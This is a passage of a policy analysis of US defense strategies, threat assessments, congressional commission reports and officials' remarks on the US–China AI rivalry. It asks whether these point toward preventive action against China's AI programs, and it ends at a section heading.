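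Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and contracts that allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of them. The memorandum mentions adversaries and an enemy but not China, and it contains no order to act against a foreign AI program. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that when Hegseth repeated "speed wins" in a speech three days later, he was again talking about the Pentagon's own AI office.

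The description of Project Grant, one of seven projects that the memorandum launches, fits this reading less well. The project is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." This could mean varying patrols, exercises or cyber operations and using software to measure how a rival reacts. Deterrence would then be closer to coercion, because the United States would be applying pressure before anyone had attacked. It could also mean better analysis for planners, which would explain why Hegseth lists the project under intelligence and not warfighting. His single sentence doesn't make clear which he means, and he doesn't name the target of the pressure.

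The other projects lean toward attack, as the organizational theories would predict. One is for developing new ways of fighting with and against AI, one is for building AI agents to help with tasks from campaign planning to the kill chain, and one is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." None is specifically for repairing vulnerable software or protecting bases. But another is for simulation, and two are for everyday work, including a service that offers commercial models to all three million Pentagon personnel.

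The memorandum's most disputable claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to do what its makers intend but in government offices often means agreement between departments. If he means the technical sense, he reverses Hicks's position by accepting less reliable systems in exchange for speed. In RAND's crisis exercise, worry about safety was associated with openness to an understanding with China, so an official taught to see slowness as the greater danger would probably be less open to one.

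The memorandum could also make a crisis more dangerous without making anyone more aggressive. Suppose officers use a new model to help draft options for the president, and a waiver let them skip some of the testing. If the model overestimates the chance that a strike would succeed, the options will be worse, and people under time pressure may not notice.

Hegseth's language about how long an American or Chinese lead would last, though, weighs against preventive attack. He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future," with constant updates and no finish line. This resembles Work's view that rivals will keep catching up much more than a belief in a permanent first-mover advantage. Hegseth doesn't mention AGI.

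### Strength, not confrontation

Two weeks later Hegseth signed the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which has a very different tone. It puts defense of the US homeland first and China second. It seeks to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and denies any wish to dominate, strangle or humiliate it. The Pentagon promises a wider range of contacts with the PLA to reduce the risk of clashes and escalation. It also plans deterrence by denial, with a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

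The strategy hardly mentions AI, even though the same secretary had declared an AI arms race that month. The section on China discusses its economy, its military spending and the reach of its forces, but not its AI. The only mention is in a passage on American arms production, where AI is one of the new technologies that could help factories produce more.

The strategy contains the premise of an argument for preventive war. It describes China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century, and says its power is growing. But Hegseth's Pentagon argues that a balance of power can produce a "decent peace" that China could also accept, rather than concluding that it would be better to fight soon. This is evidence, at least from public documents, against the theory that military organizations come to see war as inevitable.

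The strategy's soft wording is better evidence of what President Trump wanted from China in early 2026 than of what officers and analysts believed. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, internal debates about China reportedly delayed the release while the administration was negotiating over trade, and military leaders reportedly objected to parts of the strategy during drafting. The text refers to Trump 47 times. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* suggests that the Pentagon wanted to leave him room to maneuver before a planned visit to Beijing. It adds that US officials had given China similar reassurances in private before, but had not put them in recent published strategies. The strategy also shows that a president can change how the Pentagon describes China, which would matter in a crisis.

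The passage on deterring China ends with the Pentagon's promise to keep the ability to carry out "devastating strikes" on targets anywhere in the world, including from bases in the United States, while it builds its defenses in the Pacific. Elsewhere the strategy praises the June 2025 strike on Iran's nuclear facilities as proof of this ability. An attack on a Chinese data center would be far harder and more dangerous, but it is the kind of operation the Pentagon has promised to be able to perform if a president asks for one.

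The 2018 and 2026 strategies both use the language of prevention for nuclear weapons. The 2018 strategy's objectives included preventing hostile states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and the 2026 strategy repeats Trump's position that Iran "will not be allowed" to acquire nuclear weapons. Neither puts AI in this category. If officials described AGI as a weapon of mass destruction, they could apply an existing policy of prevention and cite a recent strike as precedent. But the strike would be a poor precedent for action against China, which already has nuclear weapons and could retaliate with them.

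### What changed and what stayed the same

| Document | The rival | What AI is for | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset, 2014–2018 | China and Russia, as "competitors" | Better battle networks | Run experiments, buy what works, deter a conventional war |
| National Defense Strategy, 2018 | China and Russia, as revisionist powers | One of eight technologies for future wars | Stronger forces and alliances, with non-aggression as a goal |
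| AI strategy, 2018 | China and Russia, as investors in military AI | Image analysis, maintenance, decisions | Adopt AI, fund safety research, hold military talks |
| National Defense Strategy, 2022 | China, as the "pacing challenge" | Commercial technology to adopt quickly | Strengthen deterrence |
| AI strategy, 2023 | China and other competitors | Better and faster decisions | Improve data, field AI quickly and responsibly |
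| AI memorandum, January 2026 | Unnamed adversaries | Faster fighting, intelligence and office work | Remove internal barriers, field new models within 30 days |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | China, as a power to deter but not dominate | Arms production | Denial defense, talks with the PLA, long-range strike forces |

The Pentagon's description of China and its attitude to safety change a good deal from one administration to the next. This gives some support to Kier's argument that civilian leaders set the limits for military thinking, because organizational interests alone would not explain why Hicks rejected an arms race and Hegseth embraced one about two years later. The Pentagon's response to Chinese progress in AI changes much less. Under presidents of both parties, it has tried to adopt AI faster and prepared to defeat a Chinese attack.

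None of these documents recommends sabotaging or bombing Chinese AI projects, and none proposes a treaty to limit AI. A defense strategy covers what the Pentagon itself should build and do, while the State Department negotiates treaties and the Commerce Department runs export controls. The documents would probably include little about either option even if the Pentagon's leaders strongly favored it, so the lack of a call for attacks is weak evidence of restraint.

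They also offer little guidance on a sudden breakthrough. Work, Austin and Hegseth all describe a long contest in which both sides keep improving. A president who heard that a Chinese company was six months from AGI would find advice in these texts to field AI faster and strengthen defenses, but none on whether to let the training run finish. Advisers would have to work that out themselves, and the habit of thinking in terms of a race might then influence them more than anything in the written policy.

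### What stays secret

The public versions leave out a great deal. The 2018 text is a summary of a classified strategy. CSIS explains that Congress asked for a classified document because earlier public ones had not been candid about tradeoffs, and it is unclear whether a longer secret version of the 2026 strategy exists. Hegseth's AI memorandum also has a classified annex, and he orders officials to speed up the "special initiatives" described there and in other secret annexes. These initiatives could be anything from new sensors to operations against foreign computer networks.

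War plans are separate documents that the combatant commands write and the Pentagon does not publish. Work told Eliason that the Pentagon was revising its plans for five problems, including China and Russia, to fit the national strategy and account for new technologies such as AI. An option to attack Chinese AI facilities would belong in a war plan.

The absence of a plan to sabotage Chinese laboratories from the public strategies is almost worthless as evidence, because the Pentagon would keep such a plan secret. The orders in the public documents are better evidence of what the Pentagon intends, because they go to the people who have to carry them out. Hegseth presumably means it, for example, when he gives offices 30 days to name three AI projects.

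In one reported case, the Pentagon's secret wording on China was harsher than its public wording. According to CSIS, classified interim guidance from Hegseth's Pentagon in March 2025 reportedly called China the "sole pacing threat" and made a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan the main scenario to plan for, alongside defending the homeland. The strategy published ten months later uses neither the label nor the word Taiwan, so its gentler language is a poor guide to what planners are working on. But the secret guidance, as reported, was about stopping a Chinese invasion, not stopping China from developing a technology.

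## What threat assessments and commissions have told Congress

Congress has its own sources of advice about Chinese AI. By law, the Pentagon must report every year on China's armed forces, and the intelligence agencies must report every year on threats to the United States. These reports describe the rival and mostly leave the response to others, while a strategy mainly covers what the Pentagon plans to do. Congress has also set up commissions of outside experts, which both describe the rival and recommend laws and spending.

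The annual reports cover what a rival could do more than what it intends, partly because factories, tests and exercises are easier to observe than intentions. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later the intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. Both can be true, but someone who read only the first could easily think war was two years away. The same mistake is easy to make about AI, because a model that writes office software can often write malware too, so almost any Chinese progress adds to what the PLA could do.

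### The Pentagon's report on China's military

The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) belongs to a series that Congress has required for 25 years. Its preface describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years and gives Beijing the same reassurances as the National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon published a month later. The chapters that follow are much harsher, describing a historic military buildup that has made the US homeland increasingly vulnerable. The president's wish for good relations seems to have changed the preface more than the analysis.

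The Pentagon reports that Chinese companies and universities made progress in 2024 on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and narrowed the gap with the leading American models. It doesn't say how large the gap was. It lists three military tasks for which such models are useful: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring fake content for influence campaigns. It also says that China is investing in AI for drones and for collecting and analyzing intelligence. It gives less evidence of actual use, though it reports that state-affiliated Chinese hackers had used AI to scout networks, help deceive people and refine their commands.

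The PLA calls future warfare "intelligentized." Chinese leaders believe the next revolution in military affairs will come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing. Under the PLA's main concept for fighting the United States, a network of sensors and command posts would gather data, AI would process it quickly, and commanders would use the results to find weak points in the American system and strike them with forces from every service. This closely resembles the battle networks that Robert Work wanted AI to improve and the "decision advantage" in the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy. The Pentagon adds that the PLA is still working out the theory and doctrine.

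Some of the report plays down Chinese abilities. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, Chinese arms makers advertised AI for drone swarms and for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside fighters. The Pentagon judged these features to be either hopes for the future or modest tools for narrow tasks. Chinese uncrewed systems advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or otherwise guide them heavily. The inclusion of these findings suggests that the Pentagon was not set on exaggerating the threat. The Pentagon also says China's AI sector is short of advanced chips. Chinese companies had responded by getting more out of weaker chips, stockpiling, smuggling through shell companies, expanding domestic production and acquiring foreign talent and designs, sometimes illegally. Huawei, for example, had used shell companies to obtain about two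 million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The Pentagon's report mostly treats AI as one military technology among several. The executive summary lists it with biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, and a later chapter groups it with quantum technology, microchips and batteries. According to the report, the PLA hopes new technologies will give it "assassin's mace" weapons, which would bring decisive victory through surprise, but the report doesn't predict that AI will fulfill this ambition. The passages on AI don't mention AGI or propose stopping China's progress by force or any other means.

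The assessments do, however, make commercial progress look military. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Beijing encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. The Pentagon describes conferences, research funds and state laboratories that give the PLA an opportunity to put private breakthroughs into military systems. That opportunity may not lead to a working weapon, and the Pentagon has similar arrangements at home. It began offering Google's Gemini to its staff the same month it published its report on China's military, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. Still, if a Chinese company came within six months of AGI, analysts used to this way of thinking would probably classify its data center as a military asset from the start, which would make it easier to propose the building as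 a target.

The 2024 edition focused more on fake media, at least in the passage DefenseScoop quotes. The PLA lacked staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing content for foreigners, and Pentagon officials thought generative AI might solve this problem. A year later, they had added coding and military decisions to the list of uses. Language models had become much better at coding in the meantime, so the longer list is not necessarily threat inflation.

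Old predictions are a better test of whether the Pentagon exaggerates, and the 2025 report contains one about nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to double within ten years. By 2024 it had roughly tripled, to the low 600s. Military planners who assume the worst would be expected to overestimate the growth, but the Pentagon underestimated it. This is only one forecast, and warheads are easier to count than software progress is to measure, but it suggests that the Pentagon's estimates of China are not always too high.

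### The intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment

The intelligence agencies gave AI more prominence than the Pentagon did. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and discusses it before conventional forces, space, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies increasingly describe AI in strategic as well as technical terms. All the agencies, including the CIA, produce the assessment jointly, so it is only partial evidence of what defense officials think.

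The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and say it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. According to the newspaper Dawn, they described the same 2030 goal in 2025. The agencies are making a claim about China's intentions, but the section on AI doesn't mention AGI, which is a much narrower goal than leading the world in AI.

The agencies also write that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage," but they don't say how long it would last, which matters most to the case for a preventive attack. They use the same phrase about quantum computing, where they explain that the leader could break the encryption protecting government secrets once it had a powerful enough quantum computer. For AI they list many uses, from choosing targets to designing weapons, but none that would decide a conflict by itself. The phrase therefore reads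 more like a general case for staying ahead than a warning that the country in second place would lose everything.

Other parts of the assessment favor restraint. The agencies want people to keep control of AI systems, and they warn against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat to the United States. They cite a trade agreement the US and Chinese presidents reached in Busan in October 2025 as proof that the two countries can cooperate. As with the Pentagon's preface, this restraint may partly reflect what the president wanted to hear. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) accuses the agencies of underestimating America's adversaries, especially in cyberspace and over Taiwan.

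The agencies do not discuss using force against Chinese AI, but that means little because their job is to describe threats, not to recommend policy. The assessment also covers mainly the coming year, so it is a poor guide to how the agencies would react to a sudden breakthrough.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Commissions do recommend policy, so their omissions are more informative. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the 2019 defense authorization act, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, who had led the Third Offset. The 15 members included senior people from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, along with Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND. Several of these companies sell cloud computing and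 stood to gain from more government spending on AI, a conflict of interest like that of think tanks funded by arms makers.

NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It said that if trends did not change, within a decade China could overtake the United States in AI and the US military could lose its technical edge. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work added that "we must win the AI competition" with China. American companies still lead more than halfway through that decade, but the forecast was conditional and has several years left, so it is too early to call it wrong.

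The commissioners believed in a first-mover advantage because advances in AI build on one another, so an early lead can grow. But they wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough, "like a bat-wing stealth bomber," and that the competition was unlike the race to the moon. A country that fell behind in one use of AI could still be ahead in others, and a strike on one laboratory would achieve little.

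Most of their advice was about strengthening the United States:

- Congress should double government funding for non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.
- It should spend perhaps $35 billion on making advanced chips at home, since a single plant in Taiwan produced most of the best ones.
- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

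Schmidt and Work expected the total to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They compared it to the money President Eisenhower and Congress committed in 1956 to the interstate highways, a project whose success did not depend on outdoing a rival.

The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. That lead depends on China's progress as well as America's, and the commissioners recommended working with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. But they rejected a complete break. Klein, in the South China Morning Post, quotes their view that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all technology trade.

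The commission was more open to talks than its language about winning suggests. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommends that Washington promise publicly that only people will authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same. It also calls for a regular US–China dialogue on how AI could make a crisis more dangerous. Nobody could verify the nuclear promise, but the commissioners thought it could still help. If each country felt confident that the others were keeping people in charge, it would have less reason to automate its own forces.

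The commissioners' reasoning describes an assurance game, or stag hunt, although they call the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an assurance game, a country that feels reassured prefers to hold back, whereas reassurance alone does not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Talks and promises can therefore do much more good in a crisis over AGI if it is an assurance game. A credible agreement could satisfy both Beijing and Washington if each wants AGI first only because it fears the other will get it, but they would need inspections and penalties if each would want it first in any case.

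The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that the commissioners argued a ban would deprive the United States of useful weapons, while Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be "empty ones." The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objects that this reasoning leaves racing ahead as the only choice. The criticism is partly fair. The commissioners would trust China's word on nuclear weapons, where an American promise would only restate existing policy, but not on autonomous weapons, where the United States would have to give something up. But they also asked the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways of verifying future agreements, so they did not consider the obstacle permanent.

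China has since moved some way toward the nuclear promise. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon complains that Beijing refuses to discuss measures to reduce nuclear risks, except that it has affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing probably gave up little by doing so, and abandoning a nearly finished AGI project would be much harder.

The commission's main recommendations do not include sabotaging or attacking Chinese AI projects, even though its members believed that an early lead could grow. This is some evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage doesn't automatically lead people to support force. But the commissioners wrote while the United States was ahead, when the obvious way to stay ahead was to spend more. Their advice doesn't show what they would have recommended if China had been about to win.

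### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in the commission's 2024 annual report. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of mental work. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, and congressional leaders appoint its 12 members.

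Their two main recommendations were for Congress to let the government sign large, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon to give its highest priority rating to the supplies these companies need. Manufacturers must fill orders with that rating before others. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was a secret Army program, this one would rely on private companies working under government contracts.

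The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests that AGI is something a country either has or lacks, and that getting it first could change the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The NSCAI had warned against thinking of AI as a single invention, but the later commission's proposal depends on AGI being a single achievement that one country can reach first. The recommendation doesn't estimate how close China is to AGI or suggest what the United States should do if China gets there first.

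The most dramatic advice came from civilians Congress had appointed, while the Pentagon's report was fairly restrained about AI. That fits poorly with the idea that alarm starts with military officers and spreads to civilians. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Congress asks commissions for bold proposals and the Pentagon for a description. The civilians may also have absorbed military ideas about competition, as Van Evera would expect.

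The commission called for the United States to build AGI first and did not call for attacking Chinese laboratories. But a declared American race to AGI could still make an attack more likely, because China's leaders could decide to strike American data centers to prevent the United States from building it first. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Chinese officials probably already worry that Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, could make Washington more willing to start military action against China in a crisis.

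## What service chiefs, commanders and senior officials say

The most alarmed remarks about Chinese AI in speeches and testimony have come mainly from civilians, as they have in the commissions' reports. Uniformed officers usually talk about China's ships and missiles, and about how slowly their own services adopt AI. The setting of each remark matters because people seeking money from Congress or help from technology companies have a reason to stress the danger.

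Speakers often run three claims together:

- China is catching up with the United States in AI.
- AI will decide future wars.
- The United States must act against China's AI program, for example by cutting off its chips, sabotaging its laboratories or bombing its data centers.

An official who believes that China is catching up and that AI will decide wars may want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster rather than act against China.

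### The chairmen of the Joint Chiefs

In 2016 the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Gen. Paul Selva, told an audience at CSIS that the military was "barely scratching the surface" of AI in conventional warfare, USNI News reported. Four years later the chairman, Gen. Mark Milley, said the United States had to fully embrace AI and robotics to stay superior to China, according to The Star's *Eyeing China, top US general sees tech revolution on battlefield* (2020).

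Milley came close to saying that AI will decide wars. In December 2021, he said that whoever masters AI and combines it with robots, sensors and long-range weapons will have "an extraordinary advantage, at least in the opening rounds of an armed conflict." The U.S. Air Force's *Deterrence Ensures Great Power Competition Doesn't Become War, Milley Says* reports that he concluded the United States should develop these abilities quickly to strengthen deterrence. However, an advantage that is greatest at the start of a war could also tempt a country to strike first. In remarks that the 315th Airlift Wing published, Milley said that mastering AI and other new technologies could bring a "perhaps decisive advantage," but added that every country already had access to them and that many were not secret. If he is right, Washington would gain little by trying to keep them from China.

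Gen. Dan Caine, the current chairman, has sounded more worried in front of technology companies than in front of Congress. He told a Google event by video that America's adversaries were "building faster, integrating more aggressively," MeriTalk reported, and he asked industry to work more closely with the government. Caine, in *PB27 Posture Written Statement*, his testimony on the 2027 budget, calls China "an enduring concern" and says the American advantage is growing as the military adopts AI. Both could be true if China is speeding up and the United States is speeding up more. But an officer who exaggerated mainly to get money would have put the alarming version in the budget testimony. (The mild wording on China may also reflect the president's wish for good relations with Beijing, as it seems to in the 2026 strategy.)

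At Vanderbilt University in April 2026, Caine said autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do." According to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026), he also complained that people in the Pentagon used language models less than his audience did. In the reported remarks, he compared the Pentagon with American civilians, not with the PLA.

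### Two service chiefs and the Indo-Pacific commander

In written budget testimony to the Senate on May 19, 2026, Adm. Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, bases his argument on China's "rapid naval expansion." Caudle (2026), in *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, requests $21.6 billion for 4,612 weapons, among much else, and presents AI as a help in training sailors and repairing ships. That month he also told The Washington Times (2026) that he wanted to rely more on autonomous systems because he could not outbuild China. His interest in autonomy seems to be a response to China's shipbuilding more than to its AI research.

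Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll and Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, mention AI once in *On the Posture of the United States Army* (2026), in a list with batteries and sensors, and don't mention China. They justify changing the Army by citing the war in Ukraine and the service's own waste. The organizational theories predict that each service will cite Chinese AI as a reason to buy what it already wants, but neither statement makes that argument.

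At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025, Adm. Samuel Paparo, who heads Indo-Pacific Command, called AI the "nonlinear tool" that would let US forces see, decide and act before an enemy could, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. In his written testimony to the Senate, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (2026), Paparo says that in a crisis his forces will move faster than any adversary "to obtain first mover advantage while mitigating the risk of miscalculation." He uses "first mover advantage" to mean acting first in a crisis, not holding a lasting lead in technology. A commander who counts on acting first may press a president to decide quickly, which fits the theory that officers favor offense because it reduces uncertainty.

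Other remarks by Paparo fit that theory badly. He told the Reagan forum that cheap drones favor the defender because they make territory so hard to seize, and he wants them for a "denial defense" of the First Island Chain. His written testimony says the command has built diplomatic, economic and financial options into its major plans, which Sagan expects officers to neglect. Its section on China lists missiles, satellites, nuclear weapons and ships but not AI.

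Paparo came closest to calling for action against China's program at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on April 21, 2026. Senator Jack Reed asked about the president's decision to let China buy H200 chips, which are useful for advanced AI. Paparo called the Chinese "fast followers" who improve on what they take. Robert Work had used the same phrase for a rivalry he thought the United States could manage. Paparo then said he had "deep concerns with anything that enables them to become a better AI-powered headquarters" (hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Indo-Pacific Command*, 2026).

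Witnesses at such hearings have reasons to agree with the senator who is asking. That morning Paparo also agreed that the Air Force should have 200 B-21 bombers and that more ballistic missile submarines would help, and he described military uses for Bitcoin when a senator raised a national Bitcoin reserve. But agreeing with Reed about chips meant questioning a decision by the president, so his concern was probably sincere. He was concerned about helping the PLA run a war, and he didn't say that the United States should stop Chinese companies from reaching AGI.

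### Civilian officials

Hegseth used the strongest race language. On January 12, 2026, three days after signing his AI memorandum, he told an industry audience at SpaceX in Texas that the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race." Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* (2026) reports that he also promised to "win this race" by making the US military "AI-first." As in the memorandum, he attacked the Pentagon's own obstacles. According to Air University, he also announced plans for data centers on military land and thanked Elon Musk, whose company xAI was about to supply the Pentagon with its Grok model.

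Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the Reagan forum that the United States was ahead, but that China could mobilize people and data from the top down and "has no rules" in cyberspace. In August 2026, at an AI event held in Washington by the news site Breitbart, he warned that losing the lead would endanger American military and economic superiority. He added that the race could affect whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevails. This is closer to a winner-take-all view than anything in Hegseth's memorandum. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported the August remarks in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), so their exact wording is uncertain. The headline says that China could overtake the United States, but the sentence quoted from Michael only describes what would happen if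 the United States were not in the lead.

Radha Plumb, who ran the Pentagon's AI office under President Biden, gave a similar warning in April 2025. She said the United States might lose its technological superiority unless it developed and deployed AI faster, according to Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025). She proposed that cloud companies, infrastructure builders and federal agencies work together.

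CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who is outside the defense establishment, has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons," according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). That comparison could make it easier to treat Chinese AI as the United States has treated Iran's nuclear program. So far, though, officials have mostly used the rivalry to win domestic arguments. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside the administration answered, "What about China?" In a dispute over whether the Pentagon should ban Anthropic, one of its own suppliers, a former senior official said it would be "unilateral disarmament" to stop using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

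### The claim that China had already won

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years." He called it "already a done deal," Insurance Journal (2021) reported. He had just resigned in protest at how slowly the military was modernizing its technology.

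The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, replied that this was "absolutely not true." According to Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021), he argued that the Pentagon worked closely with industry and allies, while China was "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks to learn what others knew. Iyer conceded that China was very good at using AI to control its own people. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) dismissed Chaillan's claim, while a China analyst told Verdict that "the guy's right." Chaillan later wrote on social media that he had never said the United States had lost, only that it would lose if it did nothing, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier phrase "a done deal."

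Both men had a stake in the argument. Verdict noted that Chaillan's LinkedIn profile listed him as founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies, and Iyer was defending a system he helped to run. American companies still lead five years later, so the contest was not over in 2021, but Chaillan's forecast was for 2036 at the earliest. In the reported exchange, the two men argued about whether the Pentagon was good at software, and neither proposed doing anything to China's program.

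### Officers who ask for limits and talks

Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejects the idea that the United States has "lost" to China. His testimony for a Senate forum on AI, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), says the PLA has the same trouble as the Pentagon in getting AI into wide use. He worries more about a "race to the bottom," in which leaders on each side hear exaggerated claims about the other's military AI, know little about its real state, and hurry untested systems into service. Each side then takes the other's haste as proof that it must hurry too.

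He proposed official and unofficial talks, starting with the United States and China, that would include defense officials with practical experience of AI. He also asked the intelligence agencies to keep an up-to-date comparison of American, Chinese and Russian AI, covering how each military actually uses it. The comparison could correct exaggerated claims about the threat or confirm that the threat was real.

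In the same testimony, Shanahan also says that rapid adoption of AI could bring "perhaps even decisive" advantages, asks for much more money and says the United States "cannot afford to slow down." He therefore accepts most of the claim that AI will decide wars, and concludes that Washington should both adopt AI quickly and talk with China. He has maintained this position since, challenging the "AI arms race" narrative in CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025) and discussing unofficial US–China meetings on AI in CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026).

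Several officers have asked for limits on what machines may decide. Milley said in June 2023 that people, not computers, should make life-or-death decisions in war, but added that some "adversarial countries" took a different view, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war* (2023). Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says people should also make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and cites the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi as a sign of growing consensus. At the Reagan forum, Paparo favored relying on machines more for defense and keeping human control over offensive operations.

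Milley also avoided treating war with China as inevitable. He wrote in a defense university journal that war was going through its largest change in recorded history, but he called "preventing great power war" the great challenge of the day. Delaney reports in *Xi Jinping has yet to decide whether to order Taiwan unification* that Milley told the National Press Club Xi had not yet decided whether to order unification with Taiwan by 2027.

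Shanahan, who is retired and can speak freely, most clearly supports talks with China about AI. The serving officers asked for deterrence and better equipment, which are what their jobs cover. Chinese officials may be willing to talk. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told reporters that they seem more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons.

### How often officials call for action against China's program

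The table covers 12 statements and counts only what the testimony or press accounts contain.

| Speaker | Date and setting | China is catching up | AI will decide wars | Act against China's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milley, chairman | December 2021, Pearl Harbor anniversary | Not reported | A large advantage, at least early on | No |
| Chaillan, former Air Force official | October 2021, newspaper interview | Has already won | Not reported | No |
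| Shanahan, retired general | December 2023, Senate forum | Has the same problems | Perhaps | No, wants talks |
| Plumb, former Pentagon official | April 2025, public remarks | Could overtake | Not reported | No |
| Paparo, Indo-Pacific commander | December 2025, defense forum | Not reported | Yes, through faster decisions | No |
| Michael, under secretary | December 2025, defense forum | Behind, but mobilizes quickly | Not reported | No |
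| Hegseth, secretary | January 2026, speech at SpaceX | Unnamed rivals are racing | Yes, the fastest innovator wins | No |
| Caine, chairman | 2026, budget testimony | No claim about AI | One of several advantages | No |
| Paparo | April 2026, Senate hearing | Copies and improves | Wants the advantage | Worried about chip sales |
| Caudle, Navy chief | May 2026, budget testimony | In ships | AI helps with training and repairs | No |
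| Driscoll and LaNeve, Army leaders | May 2026, budget testimony | China not mentioned | One of several new technologies | No |
| Michael | August 2026, Breitbart event | Could overtake | The leader gains military power | No |

Only one of the 12 statements points toward action against China's program, and it concerns withholding American chips. None calls for sabotage or an attack. The sample is small, but reporters are more likely to quote alarming sentences than dull ones, which should have made calls for action easier to find. Finding almost none is some evidence that officials rarely make them in public.

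### From public remarks to private advice

Speeches are good evidence of what officials take for granted. Hegseth, Paparo and Shanahan disagree about a good deal, but all three assume that the United States must keep its lead in military AI and is adopting the technology too slowly. Their successors would probably start from the same assumptions in a crisis, and anyone proposing to pause American development would have to overcome those assumptions.

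Speeches are poor evidence of what the speakers would advise in private. An officer who favored sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would not say so at a budget hearing, and one who opposed the president's policy would have reason to keep quiet. Officers have more reason to do so under Hegseth, who has fired or sidelined a number of senior officers. Legis1 reports that the firing of Gen. Randy George, LaNeve's predecessor, "cast a shadow" over a Senate hearing in 2026.

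According to Caine's budget testimony, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands are supposed to take guidance from the president and secretary, then prepare a full range of military options with the risks and consequences of each. If a president asked how to stop a Chinese training run, the staff would therefore have to prepare military options, including some that no general had ever mentioned in public.

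## Whether China is running the race that US officials describe

Americans who speak of an AI race with China often don't say what they think China is racing toward. It could be AGI, better weapons, or a larger share of the market for chatbots and robots. China's goal would matter to a president who heard that a Chinese company was six months from AGI. If Beijing had spent years trying to get there first, the company would appear to be completing a state plan. If not, the company might have succeeded on its own, and Chinese leaders could be almost as surprised as American ones.

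### The case against a race to AGI

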